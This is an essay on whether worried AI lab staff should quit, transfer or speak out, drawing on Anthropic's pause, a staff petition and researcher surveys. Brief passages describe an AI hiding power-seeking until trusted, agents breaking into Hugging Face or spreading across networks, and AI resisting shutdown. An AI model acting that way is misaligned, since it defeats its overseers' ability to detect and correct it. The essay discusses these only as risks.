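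Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. By late November, it had also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Employees still on capabilities teams there might reasonably ask to move too.

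Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in so close a race. Lifland estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model behind this figure gives a slightly low estimate. Anthropic has also promised to try waiting 14 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

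Those estimates leave out whatever Anthropic does during the six weeks to make its model safer and harder to steal. But the delay may not have cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors reward a pause, pausing is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, and the company has less of an excuse for not pausing longer. Another LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, which people outside the company can't easily check.

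Zarkesh gives Anthropic a lot of credit for these decisions but still finds its overall effect hard to defend. He describes a gradual drift. The company was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually people there came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably, partly by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on the same goal.

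Anthropic's record is decent evidence that it will make moderate sacrifices for safety, perhaps more readily than some of its rivals. There is far less evidence that it would accept falling behind. Carlsmith, who works there, says he is wary of any case for the company that relies on it taking steps that would cripple its business.

### An argument available to every lab

Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the careful-company argument in an open letter asking lab researchers to reconsider their jobs. Each American company, he writes, believes it must reach recursive self-improvement first because only it will deploy the technology morally. People say much the same about the United States and China. Bengio replies that none of the companies and neither country is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, it hardly matters which company or country leads.

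Even if he is wrong about that, the argument can raise the risk of catastrophe when staff at every lab follow it. Suppose there are five evenly matched labs, and 100 capabilities researchers at each do work like that in the invented example. Before allowing for replaceability, each lab moves forward by about 18 days. The labs' relative positions don't change, but everyone has 18 fewer days to prepare. At two percentage points a year, that raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a point. Yet each of the 500 researchers, taking everyone else's work as given, could conclude from the first row of the table that their own job made the world safer.

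A researcher's confidence that their own company is the most careful is poor evidence that it is, when people at the other four labs feel the same about theirs. Some of them may still be right, since one of the five may really be the most careful.

Outsiders' opinions are more useful here. In June 2026 Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind urged strong researchers to join Anthropic, a direct competitor, and praised its governance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can technically override the company on safety, for example by stopping a release. But a former employee told The Verge that the trust has no meaningful power, according to Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in the same article, thinks people will simply have to decide whether they trust the trustees and founders to balance society's interests.

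Zarkesh also points out that the third step gives Anthropic an incentive to go on distrusting the other companies, because that distrust is its justification for pushing the frontier. The more charitably its staff judge OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds. He found this uncomfortable, and says he only saw how far he had been reasoning towards a convenient answer after he left and had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere.

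Distrust can also help cause the race assumed in the first step. Any agreement to slow down will involve judgment calls that outside evaluators can't settle, so the labs will need some trust in one another. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic's hawkish view of its rivals and of China has already set back cooperation. He adds in his letter that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

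The China version is harder to dismiss than the one about American rivals. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and many people who distrust every American lab would agree. But the work may not widen the lead over China by much. Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has sped up Chinese labs through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. (RogerDearnaley thinks that American companies have recently made this much harder.)

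The worry about China also does not clearly favour going as fast as possible. Lifland proposes pausing AI research soon, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Under that plan, capabilities staff would have a reason to keep their skills, but not to work at full speed over the next year.

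### When should a careful company drop out?

Someone who works at a lab because it is careful should have some idea of what evidence would show that helping it compete is no longer justified. People who defend working there for this reason have said a little about this.

Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, doesn't think a company should stop at any particular level of capability. If it had a strong case that its AI was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause, however capable the AI was. But if the AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in it and would turn to safety research. Between these cases, where nobody is sure, the decision would depend on what stopping could achieve, and he would ask the policy team about that. An announcement might persuade governments and other companies to act, or people might laugh at it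 and carry on.

Most real decisions will probably fall in between, for a reason Karnofsky himself has explained. He told Wiblin that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing suspicious, and to be helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of almost everything. The concrete signs would then appear too late or never. A company that waited to catch the AI misbehaving before it stopped would continue in one of the cases where it most needed to stop.

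Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic shouldn't shut down alone at present, but that a time may come when it should drop out of the race and work on advocacy, or on alignment research that it gives away. He doesn't specify what would show that the time had come. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages its models' risks, used to contain commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about those risks. According to Mowshowitz, the third version dropped these commitments, and Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The decision to leave the race now rests mainly on the judgment of the company's leaders, who would have to make it when the commercial pressure to go on was strongest. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident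 that they would leave.

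## Do worried employees do more good by leaving or by staying?

An employee who thinks the work does harm can leave long before the company drops out of the race. But the lab then loses someone who worries about the harm, as well as their research, and people who agree that the work is harmful disagree about whether leaving does more good than staying.

### What resignations do to a team

The best-known argument for staying is that leaving has a selection effect, because a lab's outlook changes when its most worried staff leave. Proponents expect the average replacement to be slightly less competent and much less aware of risk. They say that if many worried researchers had quit the field years ago, today's labs would disclose less, hide more problems and give less support to regulation or a pause. One proponent guesses that shaming researchers into quitting might slow progress by 1 percent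 and reduce the field's awareness of risk by 10 percent.

Suppose 20 people on a team of 100 are worried. Ten of them resign, and the company hires ten replacements, one of whom is worried. The team now has 11 worried members, 45 percent fewer than before. If the replacements are 5 percent less productive than the people who left, the team's output falls by half a percent.

The company's hiring makes little difference here. If the ten new hires were as likely to worry as the original team, two of them would be worried, bringing the total number of worried employees to 12. The total would return to 20 only if all ten new hires were worried.

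How much the drop from 20 worried people to 11 matters depends on how the lab makes decisions. If the team splits at random into project groups of five, the chance that a group includes at least one worried person falls from 68 percent to 45 percent. That is a serious loss if one sceptic is enough to make a group stop and check something. But if the chief executive decides everything, 20 worried people may achieve no more than 11 would.

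Using the invented numbers for a single researcher, each person's work in the harmful case raised the chance of catastrophe by 2 in 10 million, so ten departures lower it by 2 in a million. Suppose the lab later has to decide whether to hold back a suspicious model, and the right decision would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The departures do more harm than good if they make the right decision less likely by more than 1 in 5,000. Even if a year of preparation removes 35 percentage points of risk, that threshold rises only to about 1 in 150.

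The calculation that seems to strongly support staying can also support leaving. Ten former employees need only make an equally valuable law more likely by 1 in 5,000 to cancel the damage. Supporters of leaving say that staying should be compared with putting the same effort into changing the company from outside, and that the answer depends on how much the company can still be reformed. Unless the person is exceptionally productive, the labour they withdraw probably matters less than whether people will listen to them more inside the company or outside it.

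### What can insiders achieve?

80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) suggests that employees can become part of a company's "conscience". They can organise internal complaints, report wrongdoing to outsiders or resign, and discussing these issues with colleagues may help build a culture that takes safety seriously. But the review expects that in many cases objecting won't make a difference, or could backfire, and it advises against taking a job mainly to influence the company.

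There are some examples of employees influencing their labs from the inside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page written partly for current lab staff, describes OpenAI employees who raised concerns publicly and privately about the company's political activities and got meaningful clarifications and commitments. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, went further and described elite researchers as reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, a company gives up much less by changing its political activities than by slowing down a training run, so the OpenAI example is weak evidence about whether staff could win a slowdown.

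The page also warns current staff that their influence "may disappear soon". A plausible reason is that labs will depend less on any particular researcher as AI systems do more of the research. If so, someone who plans to build influence for several years and use it later may lose it before then.

Access to information is a better reason to stay. Bengio wants safety-minded staff to leave, but he concedes that people at the labs have vastly more information and resources than the public. An employee can notice that a company is ignoring a test result, record an objection at the time and, if necessary, take the evidence to a regulator. Capabilities staff may be the first to see some of this evidence, since they watch the training runs. Former employees still know a good deal, but the field moves so fast that their knowledge goes out of date within months.

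Staying also looks easier to reverse, because a researcher can resign next year but may not get the job back after resigning. This helps only if the researcher can still judge fairly next year whether to leave, which critics of the labs doubt.

### Who influences whom?

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, tells everyone at a frontier lab to quit. She was writing for effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied many of the labs' safety staff. She thinks trying to shape the companies made some sense when they were small. Now, she argues, one safety-minded recruit has no chance of influencing a company of a thousand people that has duties to investors, and the company influences the recruit instead.

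One of her commenters put this more carefully, saying that people tend to underrate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgment, and to overrate their influence on others compared with others' influence on them. Almost everybody feels like a net influencer. But all the influence one person exerts is received by somebody else, so the net across a whole company must be zero. A senior researcher may well be above zero, but most of the staff can't be far above it.

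Some of the experts 80,000 Hours surveyed had seen something similar. One said that people at labs tend to have, or to develop, the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and social conformity. Another would not be surprised if a recruit befriended AI researchers, came to admire their systems and ended up calling the risk overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. According to a second-hand story, an OpenAI employee had thought hard about the job and decided it was good alignment work, but a few months after quitting was aghast at the concerns they had once dismissed. Zarkesh's account of leaving Anthropic is much the same.

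None of this shows that the people who left now see things accurately, since their new colleagues could influence them too. Plenty of lab employees also remain very worried, which is hard to reconcile with Elmore's claim that corruption is certain. One commenter said the claim didn't match their impression of people in the movement. Still, the risk justifies some precautions. Her commenters suggested that employees live well below a lab salary, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance which events would make them reconsider and which would make them leave.

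Elmore also answers the selection argument directly. When someone asked what would happen if effective altruists left the labs en masse, she said that almost nothing would change there, because the companies would follow their own agenda with or without them. If she is right, employees who leave give up no influence, because they had none. Another commenter wondered why, in that case, the companies pay these people so much. A third replied that staff can fail to make a company more careful and still help it build lucrative AI. If so, a worried capabilities researcher who stays is supplying labour without gaining any influence.

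### Respectability and silence

Safety staff can also make a company look more responsible than it is. A politician who hears that a lab employs dozens of alignment researchers may assume they have things under control. Some critics think that the quiet cooperation of these researchers helps keep the race going, and that governments would be much more likely to ask what was wrong if they all resigned together. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that a mass resignation would have this effect. Much of the ordinary work on finished models involves getting them to do what people want, the researcher argued, and most of the people doing it would stay. A company could easily present that work to politicians as alignment.

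Elmore thinks the worst harm is that people with ties to the labs keep quiet about the danger. Some have signed confidentiality agreements. Others hope a lab will hire them one day, or don't want to upset friends who work at one. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) describes the same pressure. The inside game means building trust with a company and looking for compromises, and the outside game means applying public and political pressure. Douglas thinks a sensible movement would do both, but that jobs, funding and status pull people towards the inside. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in AI safety, has never directly paid for campaigns for a pause, and junior safety researchers hesitate to criticise the labs.

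A person who quits a lab to join the wider AI safety community may find that it rewards tact too, which weakens one argument for leaving. Leaving doesn't always remove the legal pressure either. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. It dropped the practice after a public outcry.

A resignation can still attract attention that a memo will not. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that public attention to AI risk surged within days of Coxon's announcement, though the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Few people can expect that response, and later resignations will presumably get less coverage unless the person leaving knows something new.

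### Speaking out while still employed

Staff can also stay and say what they think. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Ishual and Bagiński, September 2025) asks lab employees who would prefer an international ban on dangerously capable AI to the present race to say so publicly. It doesn't insist that they quit, or even that they stop trying to win, as long as outsiders can tell that they would support a halt that applied to everyone. It also asks the AI safety community to praise staff who joined a lab and spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical about the motives of those who joined and said nothing.

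Their main reason was that a treaty depends on people knowing who would support it. They point out that the United States didn't cut its nuclear arsenal alone, but people made clear that they wanted an agreement while the country was still prepared to build more warheads. If lab researchers hide that they would welcome a halt, a politician considering one can't tell whether the experts would support it.

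The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and started a long argument. The DeepMind safety researcher declined to do what it asked. The researcher thought a ban was not remotely achievable politically, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy people at the company. The researcher didn't expect the company to fire anyone for it. It was more likely that press officers would stop approving interviews and that senior managers would start to see safety staff as troublemakers, which would make those managers harder to persuade when it mattered. The researcher thought it would be better to write a memo, circulate it widely and post the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular internal channels.

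An advocate of open statements replied that there is a huge difference between a lab saying that AI is risky and its researchers asking the world to stop every lab, including their own. Several elected officials had apparently noticed that nobody was asking for this. The advocate suggested that researchers start or end interviews with a friendly remark that the whole situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, and said that a researcher whose company withdrew permission to give interviews over such a remark should probably work somewhere else. The DeepMind researcher thought this read too much into the habits of a press office, since the people who approve interviews don't decide how to train a model.

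They disagreed less than it seemed. The advocate accepted that an honest and courageous attempt to change a lab's culture from inside is probably even better than a public statement if the researcher is unknown outside the lab. An Anthropic employee who does capabilities work said that expressing such views inside the company had not caused much social difficulty, though the same might not be true at other labs. A former OpenAI employee remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly. At one point they hardly cared whether they kept the job, but they were still scared of doing anything that might get them fired.

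Events since then have mostly favoured the people who wanted open statements. The DeepMind researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees had publicly asked for everyone to stop. Less than a year later, more than 1,200 signed Pacing the Frontier. That petition asks for much less than a ban, so the researcher may still have been right about the stronger demand, but the number of signatures suggests that many more staff were willing to speak than either side assumed. Hubinger was also not the only person at Anthropic to publicly endorse Coxon's warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Staff at OpenAI may feel less secure since it fired three safety researchers in October 2026. The company and the researchers disagree about the reasons.

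### Which choice suits capabilities staff?

Most of these arguments were about safety researchers, who may do some good just by doing their jobs. A capabilities researcher who believes the work is harmful doesn't have that defence, so if they stay in the same job, their influence has to make up for the harm.

The 80,000 Hours review draws on three surveys of people the organisation regards as experts. The first covered capabilities roles. Of the 11 people who replied, roughly four leaned against such roles for someone who wants to reduce AI risk, two leaned in favour, and five said it depended on the role, the person or the work. Half of those asked didn't reply, so the results show little more than disagreement. The survey also concerned people deciding whether to take a job, who hadn't yet built up any influence to lose.

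The review itself is firmer, calling "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress" a pretty reasonable rule, with exceptions, while nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely. It advises against taking capabilities jobs unless one trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. It also advises lab employees to be ready to quit by keeping enough money and outside friendships to make leaving possible, and to ask themselves constantly whether they still could.

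The main choices differ in what they do to a capabilities researcher's labour and influence:

| Choice | Harmful work | Influence inside | Ability to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Stops | Mostly ends | Greatest, unless an agreement forbids criticism |
| Transfer to safety work | Stops, if the new job really is safety work | Continues, from another team | Depends on the company |
| Speak publicly and stay | Continues | Could rise or fall | In use, with some risk to the job |
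| Argue internally and stay | Continues | Continues | Unused |

Arguing internally suits employees whose opinions already have influence. One respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey favoured taking a very senior capabilities role to lobby for work on AI risk, but opposed taking a junior one for that purpose. Another said that criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer, and recommended spending at least 95 percent of one's working time on doing the job well. In a capabilities role, this means researchers have to be good at the harmful work before anyone will listen to their objections to it.

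A third respondent thought capabilities work at a large lab is justified if the person doing it honestly improves relations between labs, for example by making one lab think it 1 percent less likely that another will betray it. Few engineers could do this, and an improvement of 0.1 percent might be too small.

Transferring to safety work looks like the best default for a worried capabilities researcher. According to one survey respondent, a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has twice the impact, because they both give everyone more time and speed up alignment research. Transferring also has a smaller selection effect. If ten worried members of the imaginary team moved to safety work in the same company, the team would still have only 11 worried people, but the company would have 21. The ten might also keep having lunch with their old colleagues, who would probably take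 the risks more seriously as a result.

However, the new job has to be different enough to matter. An OpenAI safety researcher has described a personal pledge that would rule out directly improving RLHF or helping to write the company's specification for how its models should behave, despite many opportunities to do so. Others may think this too strict, but it helps to draw some line before a manager proposes a project close to it. Companies may also steer people away from risk-reducing roles. 80,000 Hours has heard of labs that encouraged applicants for such roles to try out for other jobs.

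If a transfer isn't possible, a junior researcher probably does more good by leaving than by staying to argue. They can join an outside evaluator, as Benton did (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026), or a non-profit such as LawZero, which Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio has an interest in advising people to leave, because he needs recruits. A senior researcher with a real say in an important decision may have good reason to stay until the company has made it.

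How much good an employee does by leaving also depends on whether they publicly explain why. If they resign quietly, the lab still fills the vacancy with someone who is probably less worried, and nobody outside learns of their concerns.

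## What do lab employees already believe about the risk?

Capabilities staff who already fear an AI catastrophe need less persuading than those who find it far-fetched, because they might only have to change their minds about their own jobs rather than about AI itself. The best evidence of what staff already believe is a statement that more than a thousand lab employees signed in July 2026.

### What the signers asked for

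In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of only a few sentences, the signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say people may need to buy time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow all frontier development at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

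The signatories asked for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Stan (2026) described the request correctly in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but some coverage did not, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which came from a CNN wire story. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, made the same distinction in a comment beneath the statement. She called deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure that the world may never need, and wrote that building the capacity for it is separate from deciding whether to use it.

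The signers also did not say that their own work was harmful. Amodei and Coxon both signed; Amodei continued to run Anthropic, and Coxon resigned six weeks later.

The letter's wording was deliberately vague so that, as Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign without accepting any particular account of the danger. Its "emerging risks" could refer to human extinction or to today's models breaking into other companies' computers. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that this downplayed the danger, and that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, they would have to close it. Mowshowitz would also have liked stronger language but thinks fewer people would have signed, which seems right. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone expects AI research to speed up and is uneasy about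 it, but much weaker evidence that they think catastrophe is likely.

### Who signed, and who didn't

The list had 1,134 names on launch day, July 28, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The count soon reached 1,171, and a few days later Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324. In September Nolan still reported more than 1,300, so most signers probably signed in the first week.

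Anthropic supplied 533 of the launch-day signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared slightly later counts with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

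These shares are rough because LinkedIn totals include salespeople, recruiters and former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind, for example in Google's cloud business. But these problems probably don't explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. If only technical staff had signed, at the same rate in both companies, they would have to make up three times as large a share of Anthropic's workforce as of OpenAI's to produce that difference.

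The most senior people were far more likely to sign than everyone else. Amodei and four of his co-founders signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. DeepMind's most prominent signers were its chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

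About 96 percent of the staff in the table did not sign, for many possible reasons. Some may not have seen the statement in time, and others may distrust governments more than they distrust AI. Fear of the employer is a less convincing explanation than usual, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. People could also sign anonymously. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers did, which suggests that some were uneasy about signing publicly despite the official approval.

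### Blaming the race

The signers included people who build the models as well as people who study their safety. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of his team's work every month, that this has significantly sped up the team's progress, and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. At least five OpenAI signers gave job titles in pretraining. One of them, David Clyde, was "quite afraid" of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder to find.

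Penington's remark is unusual because it is about the job. In the 70 comments that akrolsmir copied, the commenters mostly attribute the danger to the race, incentives, or competition with China. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and that no individual participant was willing to stop alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does". Swante Scholz of Google went further than most, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely, but didn't mention any particular kind of work.

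Blaming the danger on a race between companies makes it easy for employees to be frightened and keep working. If the race is the cause, the remedy is an agreement between the companies, and one engineer's contribution matters little. Some former lab staff think this excuses the companies too easily. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down. The Jerusalem Post published his remarks in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

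### What staff said in September

Coxon's resignation prompted statements much blunter than anything in the petition. Hubinger, who had already signed it, described the fear behind his estimate of more than 10 percent as shared by people at Anthropic. He thought the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

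If Marks is right, the people with the most power to slow down are also the most worried, and they have not stopped, so ignorance at the top is not what keeps the labs going. His claim calls for a little caution, though. He works on safety at a company whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its longest-serving staff were always likely to be its most anxious. The many senior signatures on the petition fit his claim, but the organisers may also have tried hardest to recruit well-known names.

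Others from several labs joined in, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's fear a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to assign to literal extinction but found the pace of progress terrifying. Later that month, in videos recorded for the non-profit Palisade Research, DeepMind's Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and an OpenAI alignment engineer described the labs as racing one another half blindfolded.

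Some critics think such warnings are marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that researchers with no stake in the companies are worried too, and that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Coxon also says that executives express their fears more strongly in private than to the press. This doesn't rule out exaggeration by particular people, but a company marketing its product would be unlikely to want so many safety researchers saying it had no plan.

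A bigger problem is that most of these people work on safety. They took their jobs because they thought AI might be very dangerous, so it isn't surprising that they still think so. Coxon's account is more informative about capabilities staff, because he had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are locked in a race to get there first, because they expect any rival to be less responsible.

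The signing rates support this contrast. But Coxon worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, so his impression of OpenAI dates from before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some people at OpenAI have clearly thought about the stakes. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Ball thinks a real loss of control is entirely possible if nobody acts.

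### What surveys can and can't add

A survey would avoid relying on people who chose to speak, and the research group AI Impacts has run the best-known one. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team contacts people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2022 it contacted researchers from two of these venues, and about 700 took part. In 2023 it expanded to six venues and got 2,778 responses.

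The question that gets the most attention asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. This is close to what people in the stopping debate mean by catastrophe. The main results are:

- In 2022 the typical answer was 5 percent. It was 10 percent when the question specified that people had lost control of advanced AI.
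- In 2023 between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.
- In 2024 over half of 1,580 respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The results only appeared in 2026.

The 2022 answers are a reason not to take the numbers too literally. Losing control of AI is one way to reach the broader outcome, so it can't be more likely than that outcome, yet the typical estimate for it was twice as high. Respondents also disagree widely. The 2023 median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, figures repeated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapts the question for a Harvard audience. Since half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less,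 the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent.

Hubinger's estimate is also more alarming than the similar survey figures because it covers only the next ten years, while the main survey question has no deadline.

Some critics argue that asking people for a probability of extinction encourages them to treat it as a serious prospect (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). A University College London team got a very different result when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Existential risk was not their main concern, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* In the same survey, 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal and 9 percent saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025).

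The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent when asked and still spend most days worrying about misinformation. This matters for persuasion because a belief that someone reports only when surveyed may have little influence on what they do at work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the loudest voices in the public debate often didn't represent researchers' opinions. However, its survey was done in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models, and opinion may have moved a long way since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had found them divided over whether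 faster or slower progress would be better.

But conference authors differ from lab staff. Alexander notes that most of the 2024 respondents were academics with no company affiliation. Many conference authors work on subjects such as computer vision or robotics and have never trained a frontier model. Lab employees see unreleased models, which could make them more worried. They also chose to work at a lab and profit from its success, which could make them less worried, although Anthropic has attracted people because they were worried. It is therefore hard to say whether the survey figures overstate or understate how worried lab employees are.

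Nobody appears to have published a survey of what employees across the frontier labs believe about the risk. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed surveying them as the first step towards a conditional walkout. Ideally, such a survey would have separate questions on the chance of catastrophe, whether respondents' own work raises it, and what they would do if it did. The AI Impacts questions cover only the first.

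### Staff who disagree

Some lab employees have considered the argument that capabilities work harms safety and rejected it. In 2025, an OpenAI employee opposed a pause on the grounds that it would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises and let computing power pile up until the pause ended. The employee felt good about accelerating capabilities and thought catastrophe very unlikely in the next few decades, but would still support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

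This position is coherent and depends mainly on timing. Arguing about how soon superintelligence could become dangerous would be more likely to change this person's mind than arguing about whether it ever would.

Some of the petition's signers also have doubts. Vie McCoy of OpenAI does not favour stopping, looks forward to a future shared with many superintelligences, and promised to fight any pause that threatened to become permanent. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also points out how much the signers disagree. At Meta, Nate Kratzer thinks the most likely outcomes are good, and an anonymous colleague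 thinks people have exaggerated the models' hacking abilities.

Lab employees who feel fine about their work are probably more common than public evidence suggests, because they have little reason to post about it and nobody has organised a petition for them to sign.

### Where the gap lies at each lab

There is too little evidence to say what employees at Meta and xAI believe about the risk. Meta's chief AI scientist is worried about unprecedented risks, but 62 signers are too few to show much about the rest of such a large company, and xAI's staff have said almost nothing.

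The evidence on Google DeepMind is only slightly clearer. Its safety researchers plainly believe in the danger, and Wang's and Turner's posts suggest that others who haven't spoken publicly do too. But its signing rate was the lowest in the table, and few people who build its models have said what they think, so there is little basis for assuming that they share the safety team's fears.

OpenAI employees seem to need persuading of different things. Pachocki and at least some of the pretraining staff already accept the danger, but would need convincing that their own work adds to it on balance. If Coxon is right, many of their colleagues don't yet take the danger seriously. Those colleagues might be easier to persuade than they seem, since they may never have examined the question closely, but someone would have to start with the basic case that the danger is real.

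Anthropic's staff need the least persuading that AI is dangerous. Many also accept that capabilities work speeds up AI development, including the capabilities researcher who counted this as a downside of the job. But most don't believe the work does harm overall, because they think the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Evidence about what Anthropic does with that position might change their minds, but more stories about how frightening the models are won't do much.

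Willingness to act is the hardest of the three to judge from what people say. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 percent higher chance that humanity survives. There is no reason to doubt him, but nobody is likely to be offered that trade. In the invented example, one researcher's work changed the chance of catastrophe by 2 in 10 million, one 50,000th of the change Thomas described.

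The Anthropic capabilities researcher said in 2025 that they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt as they did and would reason about quitting in the same way, but they saw little sign of this. The petition and the September posts suggest that more people at other labs share the fear than the researcher supposed, though very few of them have said they would stop too.

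## What has changed AI researchers' minds?

People have tried various ways of persuading AI researchers that AI is dangerous, and a few have measured the results. Nobody seems to have tested whether an argument can lead a lab employee to stop capabilities work. Most of the measurements involve academics, and the largest set of interviews is from 2022, before ChatGPT, when many researchers still doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century.

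### Talking to researchers one at a time

In February and March 2022, an interviewer had long conversations with 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. The interviewer asked when they expected advanced AI and then presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

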